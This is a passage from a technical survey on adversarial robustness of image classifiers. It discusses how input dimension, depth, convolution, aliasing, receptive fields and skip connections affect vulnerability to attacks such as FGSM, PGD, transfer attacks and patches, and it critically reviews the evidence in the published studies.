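With U = 1 and ε = 1, this comes to 99.97%. For comparison, an all-black and an all-white picture of CIFAR-10 size are about 55 apart. With U = 10,000 and ε = 1, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Real photographs have a very large U because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, and U rises with resolution because the extra pixels add little new detail. The theorem by itself therefore doesn't imply that larger pictures are harder to defend. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), by Shamir and colleagues, points out that proofs of this type rely on most points of a high-dimensional region lying close to its boundary, but natural images could all lie deep inside.

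Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies. They proved that this doesn't reduce the best achievable robustness relative to the image's ℓ2 norm. Every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at an ℓ2 budget of ε if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable at bε, and the enlarged digit's norm is also b times as large. With ordinary training, their classifiers still became far more vulnerable as the digits grew. With adversarial training, the curve of attack success against budget doubled in width each time the side length doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the theorem implies.

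The single linear unit shows why both results can hold. If a unit is trained on the original digits and each copy of a pixel is then given 1/b² of that pixel's weight, the new unit gives an enlarged digit the same score as before. Its absolute weights also have the same sum, so FGSM at a fixed ε shifts the score by the same amount despite the larger input. Random initialization, however, makes the weights b times larger than these rescaled weights. For digits enlarged to 112 × 112, the shift at ε = 0.1 is therefore 11.2, compared with 2.8 for the rescaled weights.

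Ordinary training doesn't remove this excess from a dense first layer. The copies in a block always have equal values, so gradient descent changes all their weights by the same amount, and the random differences between those weights remain unless training also penalises large weights. These differences have no effect on clean digits, for which only the sum of the weights in a block matters, but an attacker can exploit all of them by changing each copy separately. Adversarial training uses pictures in which the copies differ, so the differences between the weights affect the loss and training can reduce them. Dimension therefore increases vulnerability here through the random initial weights, which ordinary training leaves partly in place.

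Enlarged pictures are an artificial case because their extra pixels carry no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank real photographs from a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Larger pictures again made networks more vulnerable without adversarial training. But adversarially trained networks reached a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the benefit of the extra detail outweighed the harm from the extra dimensions.

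Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 with CIFAR-10 pictures. Both datasets have ten classes and almost the same number of input values (3,136 and 3,072), but CIFAR-10 classifiers were much more vulnerable with either kind of training. This is good evidence that vulnerability depends on more than dimension. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, that CIFAR-10 classes are more spread out, because CIFAR-10 is also harder in other ways and nobody can measure U for real photographs.

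### Adversarial examples in random networks

A large loss gradient makes an attack likely to succeed but doesn't prove that the answer changes. Three papers prove directly that the answer changes for dense networks with random weights and a single output whose sign gives one of two classes. Their results hold for almost any fixed input and don't depend on how the data are distributed, so they cover tasks for which a robust classifier exists.

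A linear function gives the right scale for adversarial perturbations. If w points in a random direction and x has d coordinates, the score w·x is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 length. A step of length t along w changes the score by t‖w‖, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to flip the sign. This step is 1/28 of the length of an MNIST digit and 1/388 of the length of an ImageNet picture. The papers show that random ReLU networks behave in nearly the same way.

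*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first of these results for networks in which each layer is much smaller than the one before. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* had already shown that changing a few pixels can be enough to change a network's output, but it didn't limit how much each pixel had to change, so the result might not be a valid image. Daniely and Schacham
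 bounded the total ℓ2 change to an input x of dimension d by ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and showed that gradient descent with small enough steps finds such a change.

The proof relies on the layers getting narrower. When a random matrix maps many values to few, an input change of similar size can produce any given change in the output. This remains true after deleting the columns that belong to inactive ReLUs, as long as a fixed fraction of the columns is left. Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the gradient can't become small anywhere near x. The output starts out small, so following the gradient downhill soon takes it past zero.

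In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and dropped the requirement that this layer be narrower than the input. The perturbation again has size about ‖x‖/√d, and one gradient step finds it. For ReLUs, the proof requires a hidden width somewhat above d and far below an exponential in d. For smooth activation functions, the result also covers narrower hidden layers.

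If the input is scaled to have length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order 1. For smooth activations, the second derivatives are of order 1/√d, so the gradient barely changes over any distance much shorter than √d. A step of constant length is therefore enough to make the output cross zero. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that the same step direction works for almost every input, so an attacker can reuse a single perturbation.

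Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The layers may widen or narrow, provided the narrowest is not extremely small compared with the widest. With probability at least 1 − p, a step no longer than

C · ‖x‖ · √(log(1/p) / d)

flips the sign, where C depends only on depth. Their proof splits the change in the gradient between two nearby inputs into one term per layer, each caused by the ReLUs that switch on or off in that layer, and shows that every term is small. The narrowest layer up to that point controls how small, because it limits how many independent directions the signal can still vary in.

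The constant C grows exponentially with depth in this proof, so the guarantee gets weaker for deeper networks, though this doesn't show that deeper networks are safer in practice. But Bartlett and colleagues proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random network whose depth grows as a suitable power of d can compute an almost constant function. Such a function has no adversarial examples because it gives nearly every input the same answer.

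These results show that a network's structure and random weights are enough to produce adversarial examples, without any training on data. They apply less directly to trained networks, because training makes the weights dependent on one another and increases the margins. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found bends along the attack direction, which rules out exact linearity, but the proofs only need the gradient to change little from one linear piece to the next.

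In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained dense networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled every digit to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was exactly 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units, so the predicted scale roughly held after ordinary training on one easy task. Adversarial training can take a network well outside this regime, as it did for the maxout network of Goodfellow and colleagues.

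### Depth and tabular data

Dense networks remain common targets in attacks on tabular data, where the inputs are measured features with no spatial layout. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether extra layers make such a network easier to attack. They trained five dense networks to distinguish malicious from benign traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public intrusion-detection dataset, using 78 features per connection. They also trained five networks with the same hidden layers on MNIST, and attacked all ten with FGSM.

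On clean traffic, every network detected at least 99.9% of the malicious connections. The table gives the share still detected under attack, along with accuracy on MNIST. The parameter counts are for the traffic networks and follow from the layer widths.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Detected, ε = 0.06 | Detected, ε = 0.08 | Detected, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, clean | MNIST, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
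| 64 | 5,121 | 99.8% | 93.3% | 70.0% | 88.3% | 35.3% |
| 64-128 | 13,505 | 97.8% | 88.5% | 53.3% | 88.9% | 42.5% |
| 64-128-128 | 30,017 | 95.6% | 43.1% | 28.5% | 87.4% | 47.9% |
| 64-128-512-128 | 145,217 | 95.4% | 53.9% | 32.5% | 90.7% | 50.1% |
| 64-128-512-128-64 | 153,409 | 59.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 45.1% |

On the traffic data, the deepest network did worst at all three budgets, and at ε = 0.1 it missed every malicious connection. Its overall accuracy was still 80.0% because about four fifths of the traffic was benign, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure. On MNIST, the deeper networks did better than the shallowest one at ε = 0.1.

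elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the difference to input size. With only 78 features, they argue, a shallow network leaves an attacker little room, and each extra layer adds some, whereas 784 pixels already give the attacker plenty. The first half fits the linear unit, for which the shift at ε = 0.1 is 0.9 with 78 inputs and 2.8 with 784. The second half has less support. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem, depth has no effect on the size of the gradient at initialization, so any effect of depth would have to arise during training.

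The design also makes it hard to attribute the results to depth itself, because the widths change along with the number of layers, and the deepest traffic network has 30 times as many parameters as the shallowest. Parameter count doesn't explain the pattern. Going from three hidden layers to four multiplies the parameters by almost five and slightly improves detection at ε = 0.08 and 0.1, while a fifth layer increases the parameters by only 6% and detection drops sharply. With one figure per network and no repeated training runs, some of these differences could be due to chance.

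Because FGSM was the only attack used, the better scores of the deeper MNIST networks could also be due to gradient masking. Those networks misclassified roughly one clean digit in ten, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' dense maxout network misclassified fewer than one in a hundred. On the traffic data, false alarms became rarer under attack. An untargeted attack should make them more common by pushing benign connections toward the malicious class, so the perturbations may have pushed all traffic toward the benign class instead.

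The budgets are not comparable across the two datasets, since 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for a traffic feature and a tenth of the brightness range for a pixel. FGSM also changes each traffic feature independently, whereas a real intruder can only send packets and has to keep the connection valid and the intrusion working. Many of the altered feature vectors may therefore correspond to no possible traffic. The detection rates measure how the networks respond to these vectors, and real intruders would probably find all five networks harder to evade.

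## Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer is a dense layer in which most weights are zero and the others are copies of a few values. Suppose the input is a row of six pixels and the filter has weights a, b and c. Each output is a weighted sum of one pixel and its two neighbours. If the row wraps around at the ends, the layer's weight matrix is

```
b c 0 0 0 a
a b c 0 0 0
0 a b c 0 0
0 0 a b c 0
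0 0 0 a b c
c 0 0 0 a b
```

A dense layer that turns a CIFAR-10 image into 64 maps of 32 × 32 values would need 201 million weights. A convolution with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels needs 1,728, and each of its outputs depends on only 27 of the 3,072 input values.

The attacker can still use every pixel despite the zeros, because later layers combine earlier outputs until each pixel can affect the answer. The zeros also don't shrink the gradient at the start of training, because the √d growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved holds for most plain convolutional networks too. Convolution has more effect on which perturbations work and on what the network learns from its data.

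### Shift invariance

If a picture moves one pixel to the right, the output of a convolution moves with it. Many networks then average each feature map over all positions (global average pooling), which discards the location. With wrap-around padding and no skipped positions, such a network gives exactly the same output wherever the object is. If its layers skip positions, this is only guaranteed for shifts by certain whole numbers of pixels. Most real networks pad with zeros instead and are only roughly invariant to shifts.

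*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) argues that shift invariance makes networks easier to attack. Its simplest example has two classes with one image each. The first image has a single pixel with value 1, the second a single pixel with value −1, and all other pixels are 0. A dense linear classifier can put all its weight on that one pixel, which places its boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from each image.

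A linear classifier whose score ignores position must weight all d pixels equally. With weights of 1/√d, which give a weight vector of length 1, the bright dot scores 1/√d and the dark dot −1/√d. The size of each score is the image's distance to the boundary. For an MNIST-sized image, this distance is 1/28, compared with 1 for the dense classifier, and an attacker can move the bright dot to the boundary by darkening every pixel by 1/784. The difference is larger under the maximum norm, where the dense classifier withstands any perturbation smaller than 1 and the invariant one fails at 1/784.

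Singla and colleagues proved that equal weights are the best choice even if the classifier only has to give every shifted copy the same class, not the same score. The score of an image x under weights w, averaged over all shifts, is (Σw)(Σx)/d. For a weight vector of length 1, Σw is largest when all weights are equal. Unequal weights lower this average and make some copies score worse than others, so they can only narrow the margin.

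They found the same boundary in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms, where the result of training can be calculated exactly. Ordinary trained networks behaved similarly. The smallest successful perturbation stayed close to 1 for dense networks and shrank roughly as 1/√d for shift-invariant ones.

Invariance doesn't force a network into this solution, however. A convolutional layer can have one ReLU unit that measures how far a pixel rises above 0.5 and another that measures how far it falls below −0.5. If the network averages each unit's output over the image and compares the two averages, the result doesn't depend on position, and no perturbation with an ℓ2 length under 0.5 can flip it, whatever the size of the image. These units need bias terms, which the theorem leaves out. The tiny margin therefore comes from what such networks learn, and a convolutional architecture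 can achieve a much larger one.

On real data, Singla and colleagues first compared dense networks with fully invariant convolutional ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Clean accuracy was similar, but the dense networks kept more of it under a ten-step PGD attack, especially at large budgets. A second MNIST test isolated invariance better by changing only the amount of wrap-around padding. Every network had one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole image, and the same number of weights. Without padding, each filter fits in just one position, so the network is an ordinary dense one. That network gave consistent answers to shifted digits 18% of the time, compared with 98% for the network with 28 pixels of padding. The more invariant networks were less robust.

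The evidence from larger networks is weaker. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012, gave two shifted copies of a picture the same label 78% of the time, compared with more than 85% for the other convolutional networks, and it was also the hardest to fool. On CIFAR-10, this rate was 35% for AlexNet, 29% for a sparse fully connected network, and above 75% for every ResNet. AlexNet and the sparse network lost accuracy more slowly than the ResNets as the attack budget grew, but they also had lower accuracy on clean images and differ from ResNets in much more than shift invariance.

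With some data the effect reverses. Singla and colleagues built two artificial datasets with 2,000 input values and measured the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example, with n training vectors per class:

| Data | Network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Dense | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors | Convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Dense | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
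| Waves | Convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

In the second dataset, one class contains sine and cosine waves of odd frequencies and the other contains those of even frequencies. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds no new dimensions to the class, whereas shifted copies of a random vector fill the whole space. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance does harm when it adds dimensions and so narrows the margin. Their theorem suggests another reason for the reversal. Each wave sums to zero, so no linear classifier that ignores position can separate the classes, and the convolutional network had to learn a nonlinear boundary. That boundary was two to three times as far from the data as the dense network's.

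### Small filters and high frequencies

Any picture is a sum of waves, from slow ones that span the whole image to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. A filter that averages three neighbouring pixels multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by

(1 + 2 cos 2πf) / 3.

A uniform brightness, f = 0, passes unchanged, and the fastest possible wave, f = 1/2, passes at a third of its strength. But an average over a full row of 32 pixels removes every wave that completes a whole number of cycles in the row. A filter that covers few pixels can't be selective about frequency, which is a form of the uncertainty principle in Fourier analysis.

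Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, proposed that small filters are one reason perturbations against convolutional networks contain so much fine detail. They proved for linear networks that smaller filters shift the learned function towards high frequencies. They then trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with filters from 3 × 3 to the full 32 × 32. The share of high-frequency energy in the learned function fell as the filters grew, and the differences were larger with three hidden layers than with one.

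The researchers also trained "locally connected" networks, whose filters are equally small but have separate weights at each position. These networks relied less on high frequencies, so the bias depends on weight sharing as well as small filters.

In another experiment, they added a faint signal for each class to the training and test images, at low, medium or high frequencies, and checked which networks could use it. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers, which reach roughly 35% to 41% without the signal.

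| Connections | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, small filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Convolution, full-size filters | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Only the network with small shared filters made much use of the high-frequency signals. With a single hidden layer, its accuracy on the high-frequency signal was 53.6%, so depth contributes a great deal to this ability.

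The effect of architecture also depends on the data. The 2020 tests found no difference between architectures on MNIST, which has little useful fine detail. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same work, repeated the comparison on five datasets. Networks with small filters again favoured higher frequencies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), but the results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

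The networks with larger filters were still vulnerable. In the 2020 experiments, PGD fooled every architecture on at least 99.7% of test images. Success rates this close to 100% may hide differences in how large a perturbation each network withstands. Filter size clearly affected which kind of perturbation worked, but had no visible effect on whether one existed. It could still change the score of a defence that blurs or compresses its input, since this processing removes more of a high-frequency perturbation when the attacker doesn't account for it.

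### Downsampling and aliasing

Convolutional networks usually shrink their feature maps several times before the output. A strided convolution computes its result at only every second position, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. According to sampling theory, shrinking a map avoids distortion only if the map contains no frequencies above half the new sampling rate. Higher frequencies reappear as lower ones, an error called aliasing. For example, keeping every second value of the row +1, −1, +1, −1 gives +1, +1, a uniform brightening, while starting one position later gives −1, −1. A fine pattern that a person would overlook can therefore become a broad change deeper in the network.

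Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found that an image classifier could in principle learn filters that remove high frequencies before downsampling, but doesn't prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers.

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, measured aliasing directly. They ran each downsampling convolution at full resolution, removed all frequencies too high for the smaller feature map to represent, and compared the result with the network's actual output. Among WRN-28-10s trained on CIFAR-10, networks with less aliasing tended to have higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.97 at the four places where the network downsamples. The perturbations that fooled adversarially trained networks were mostly low-frequency.

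All these networks have the same architecture, so the differences in aliasing must come from training. The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because the networks form two groups: ordinary ones with no robust accuracy and much aliasing, and adversarially trained ones with less. Adversarial training could reduce aliasing and improve robustness by separate routes. Results for a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, point the same way:

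| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 0.0% | 12.12 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 7.1% | 9.31 |
| FGSM, stopped early | 80.2% | 39.8% | 6.14 |
| FGSM, stopped when aliasing jumps | 82.9% | 52.4% | 5.78 |
| Reused gradients ("free" training) | 83.9% | 48.1% | 5.62 |
| Training scheme of Rice and colleagues | 84.6% | 46.7% | 3.99 |
| PGD | 85.1% | 56.4% | 6.30 |

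Among the last five rows, the most robust network has the most aliasing. Low aliasing distinguishes defended networks from undefended ones, but it doesn't show which defended networks are more robust.

Testing whether aliasing does harm requires changing only the downsampling. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) did this in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* with a layer that converts each map to frequencies, removes those that would cause aliasing, and converts the rest back into a smaller map. With ordinary training, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 1/255 rose only slightly, from 7.2% to 10.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.7%.

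With FGSM training the benefit was large. Networks trained this way often suffer "catastrophic overfitting", in which they keep resisting FGSM but suddenly lose their resistance to stronger attacks. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | Standard | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 18-layer ResNet | Standard, stopped early | 82.9% | 61.7% | 3.8% |
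| 18-layer ResNet | Blur before sampling | 86.2% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| 18-layer ResNet | Alias-free | 84.8% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | Standard | 86.7% | 83.6% | 0.1% |
| WRN-28-10 | Standard, stopped early | 82.3% | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| WRN-28-10 | Blur before sampling | 91.4% | 89.4% | 0.0% |
| WRN-28-10 | Alias-free | 84.9% | 53.8% | 38.4% |

The downsampling method made little difference in ordinary training, but it determined whether this form of adversarial training worked at all. Blurring, which only partly removes aliasing, didn't prevent the collapse. The best result is still below the 44.04% of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, so alias-free pooling mainly allows adversarial training to work with little compute.

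In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) report a somewhat larger benefit from structure alone. They reduced aliasing in several kinds of layer with fixed, untrained changes, which made classifiers more robust even without adversarial training. Combined with adversarial training, the changes improved robustness to ℓ2 attacks with little or no loss of robustness to maximum-norm attacks. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) extends the frequency approach with a pooling layer designed to avoid the artefacts that a sharp frequency cut leaves.

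These results fit poorly with the argument about shift invariance. Researchers first added blur filters to convolutional networks to make them more shift-invariant, which by that argument should make them easier to attack. But removing aliasing made networks slightly more robust under ordinary training. Perhaps ResNets are already so nearly shift-invariant that a bit more invariance barely reduces their robustness, while removing aliasing eliminates a separate weakness that attackers could exploit.

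### Receptive fields and adversarial patches

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect it. It is three pixels wide after one 3 × 3 convolution and five after two, and each downsampling step makes it grow faster in later layers. In a ResNet-50, the final units have a theoretical receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the usual 224-pixel image.

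This matters most for adversarial patches. A patch attacker may change the pixels in one small region as much as he likes but can't touch the rest, as if he had put a sticker on the object. If the patch is p pixels wide, each final unit sees r pixels, and neighbouring units look at regions s pixels apart, then the patch can reach at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

units in each direction. BagNet-17, which Brendel and Bethge built in 2019 by modifying a ResNet-50, has r = 17 and s = 8. A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of the picture and reaches at most 6 × 6 units out of roughly 26 × 26, or about 5%. In an ordinary ResNet-50 the same patch can reach every unit.

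A small receptive field is not enough to stop a patch attack. If the network averages the evidence from all units, a patch that produces extreme values in 5% of them can still change the answer. PatchGuard, a defence that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore finds the window of units with the most evidence for a class, masks it, and adds up the remaining evidence. Because the patch reaches a known number of units, the defender can also prove for a given picture that no patch of that size changes the answer, wherever it is placed.

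Small receptive fields reduce accuracy. A network whose receptive field is only 17 by 17 pixels can detect fur or feathers but not the arrangement of an animal's parts. BagNet-17 is about as accurate on ImageNet as AlexNet, which labels 57% of pictures correctly. A ResNet with 50 layers labels about 76% correctly. Later work avoided most of this loss. PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, masks parts of the picture instead of parts of the network's feature maps, so it works with any classifier. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and, for 62.1% of pictures, provably resisted a patch covering 2% of the picture. A small receptive field gives no such guarantee against an attacker with a maximum-norm budget, who can change every pixel and so affect every unit.

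### Comparing families of networks

The experiments with padding and pooling change one property at a time, but most comparisons between architectures use finished networks that differ in many ways at once. In the best-known of these comparisons, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet models from seven families. The models ranged from a MobileNet (from a family designed for phones) with 0.5 million parameters and 41.5% accuracy to NASNet, designed by an automatic search, with 89 million parameters and 82.7% accuracy.

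Su and colleagues drew on the same 1,000 pictures for every model and excluded those that it misclassified before the attack. Iterated attacks aimed at a random wrong class succeeded almost every time, so they compared the smallest perturbation that worked. For the six models that were the most robust at their level of accuracy, the maximum-norm size of that perturbation followed

0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy).

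The line gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that designers have sacrificed robustness for accuracy. But the line describes only the best models at each level of accuracy. One MobileNet was among the easiest models to fool even though its accuracy, 59.1%, is close to AlexNet's, so low accuracy alone evidently doesn't make a network robust.

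They also conclude that architecture matters more than size, because models from the same family needed perturbations of similar size despite large differences in depth and parameter count. For example, AlexNet and the 152-layer ResNet each have about 60 million parameters, but the ResNet's smallest perturbation is half the size of AlexNet's, according to the fitted line.

It is much harder to tell which part of the architecture is responsible. AlexNet is shallow, inaccurate and less shift-invariant than the others, and its first filters are 11 × 11 pixels where VGG uses 3 × 3. Its robustness therefore fits every explanation in this area and doesn't help choose between them. The models' training recipes also differed. Su and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated the attacks on the 327 pictures that all 18 models classified correctly, which rules out the choice of pictures as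 the cause but not the differences in training.

Su and colleagues tested transfer attacks on all 306 ordered pairs of different models. Perturbations built on the two VGG networks fooled the other models most often, under every attack. The researchers suggest this is because VGG is a plain stack of convolutions from which the other designs developed. Other perturbations transferred mostly within a family. Iterated attacks transferred almost every time between DenseNets, between ResNets or between VGGs of different depths, but much less often to other families. Transfer could also depend on direction, as Inception-v2 was a poor surrogate for attacking VGG-16, though the reverse worked well. Some of these rates come from a budget of 0.3, about ten times the 8/255 common today, so they are weak evidence of how often a faint perturbation would transfer. The models also took images of different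 sizes, so the researchers had to crop or pad the attacked images to fit.

*The Impact of Model Variations on the Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) compared newer versions of some of these designs, using 1,000 pictures that every model classified correctly. On average, three white-box attacks succeeded 73.3% of the time against Inception-v3, 48.6% against Inception-v4 and 40.2% against Inception-ResNet-v2. The two newer models are both more accurate and more robust. Su and colleagues had likewise found that fooling deeper Inception models required slightly larger maximum-norm perturbations.

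Juraev and colleagues attribute the gap between 73% and 40% to improvements in the architecture, including residual connections. But they used pretrained models and did not control for differences in training, and one of their three attacks was the single-step FGSM. Su and colleagues had reached nearly 100% success against the same three architectures with iterated attacks that searched for the budget they needed. The gap therefore reflects how well these models withstood particular attack settings, and a stronger attack might close it.

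## Skip connections, normalization and activation functions

Juraev and colleagues attributed part of the lower attack success against newer Inception models to residual connections, but those models differed in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this. Experiments that change one component at a time give clearer answers. Most ResNets and WideResNets in research on small images combine skip connections with batch normalization and an activation function such as ReLU, and each of these affects the input gradient differently.

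### Skip connections and the input gradient

A residual block computes zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(zᵢ₋₁). Here fᵢ stands for the block's own layers, usually two or three convolutions, and the skip connection supplies the first term. If Fᵢ is the Jacobian of fᵢ, the whole block has the Jacobian I + Fᵢ, where I is the identity matrix. For a network with m blocks, the input gradient is therefore

g = J₀ᵀ (I + F₁)ᵀ (I + F₂)ᵀ ⋯ (I + Fₘ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂zₘ,

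where J₀ is the Jacobian of the layers before the first block. (In the original ResNet, a ReLU follows each addition and a few skip connections contain a convolution, which adds factors to the product.)

Multiplying out three blocks gives eight terms: the identity, three terms with one F, three with two, and one with all three. Each term corresponds to a path from the output back to the input that, at each block, either passes through the layers or skips them. The 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 give 65,536 such paths, while a network without skip connections has only the one that passes through every block.

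In one dimension, if every Jacobian F equals 0.5, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 65,536 over 16 plain layers but grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁶, or about 657, over 16 layers with skip connections. Real Jacobians are matrices whose terms partly cancel, so the growth is milder. Still, a vanishing gradient is much less likely to stop an attack on a residual network than an attack on a deep plain network.

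### The skip gradient method

*Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used this formula to improve transfer attacks. Its skip gradient method multiplies every F in the product by a constant γ between 0 and 1, so a path through k blocks counts γᵏ times as much as before. With γ = 0.5, a path through three blocks keeps an eighth of its weight. The change affects only the backward pass, so the surrogate's outputs stay the same.

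The idea came from a small experiment with a ResNet-18 as surrogate and a VGG-19 as victim. Wu and colleagues ignored the gradient through the last two blocks' own layers and kept only the gradient through their skip connections, which raised the success rate from 52.5% to 62.1%. They then attacked an Inception-v3 with adversarial examples made on eight surrogates, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures that every surrogate classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten PGD steps and γ = 0.5.

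| Surrogate | Success with ordinary PGD | Success with the skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

The best surrogates were DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Wu and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better when the surrogate has more skip connections. The PGD column gives little support for this among ResNets, since the success rates for a ResNet-152, which has 50 residual blocks, and a ResNet-18, which has eight, differ by only 3.4 percentage points. Most of the gain in transfer appears only when the attacker reweights the paths through the network.

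With γ tuned to 0.2, the skip gradient method on a ResNet-152 had a 57.2% success rate against Inception-v3, compared with 50.2% for PGD with momentum and 54.0% for an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. With a DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, combining momentum and random resizing succeeded 76.7% of the time, and adding the skip gradient method raised this to 85.7%. An attacker can't tune γ on an unseen victim, but the best value depended mostly on the surrogate, so they can tune it against another network they have.

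Wu and colleagues suggest that the skip connections carry low-level information that different networks share. This fits one of their white-box tests, in which they attacked the surrogates themselves with a single step and the altered gradient beat FGSM except at budgets below about 2/255. The true gradient must be best for a tiny step. Over a longer step, the slope along paths through many blocks probably changes before the step ends, and the slope along short paths is a better guide.

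In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), Wang, Mo and colleagues add a proof that some γ below 1 aligns the attack better with the direction in which natural data become rarer. The proof covers a single residual block with two inputs, under conditions on its derivatives, so little can be concluded from it about a ResNet-152. Their experiment on Inception-v3 is more informative. That network has no skip connections, but its parallel branches contain different numbers of convolutions, so some paths through it are shorter than others. Multiplying the gradient by γ at each convolution raised transfer to VGG-16 from 29.7% to 45.4%.

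The gain against the same VGG-16 was smaller, from 16.3% to 21.0%, when the attack was transferred from a ViT-B, which does have skip connections. The method's advantage also varies with the model being attacked.

### Residual networks under direct attack

The skip gradient method makes residual networks look like a security weakness, and Wu and colleagues describe them that way. In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2020) found some evidence for the opposite. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without skip connections. The connections have no weights, so both versions had the same number of parameters. In the narrowest networks, with four filters per layer in the first stage, the residual version kept more accuracy under FGSM than the version without skip connections, and it became more robust as they added layers.

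The paper treats a network's layers as an approximate solution to a sparse coding problem, which means rebuilding the input from as few stored patterns as possible. The solution is more stable when the patterns overlap less, and skip connections lower the minimum overlap that an architecture allows. The paper's main proposal, deep pursuit, repeatedly adjusts the activations of all layers together.

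The comparison has weaknesses. With eight filters instead of four, the plain chains were more robust at two of the depths tested. Cazenavette and colleagues noticed that the residual networks in those cases had reached zero training loss very early and then stopped changing. Deep chains were also hard to train, so some of their errors under attack may be ones they would make without it. FGSM is a single-step attack, and a stronger one could change the ranking.

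Other evidence on direct attacks is mixed. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva et al., 2019), residual networks were consistently less robust than VGGs, but they were also deeper and more accurate. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) removed only the skip connections from a 20-layer and a 56-layer ResNet and measured how similar the input gradient stays when slight noise is added to the input, which tends to go with robustness. By the end of training, the skip connections made almost no difference to this similarity.

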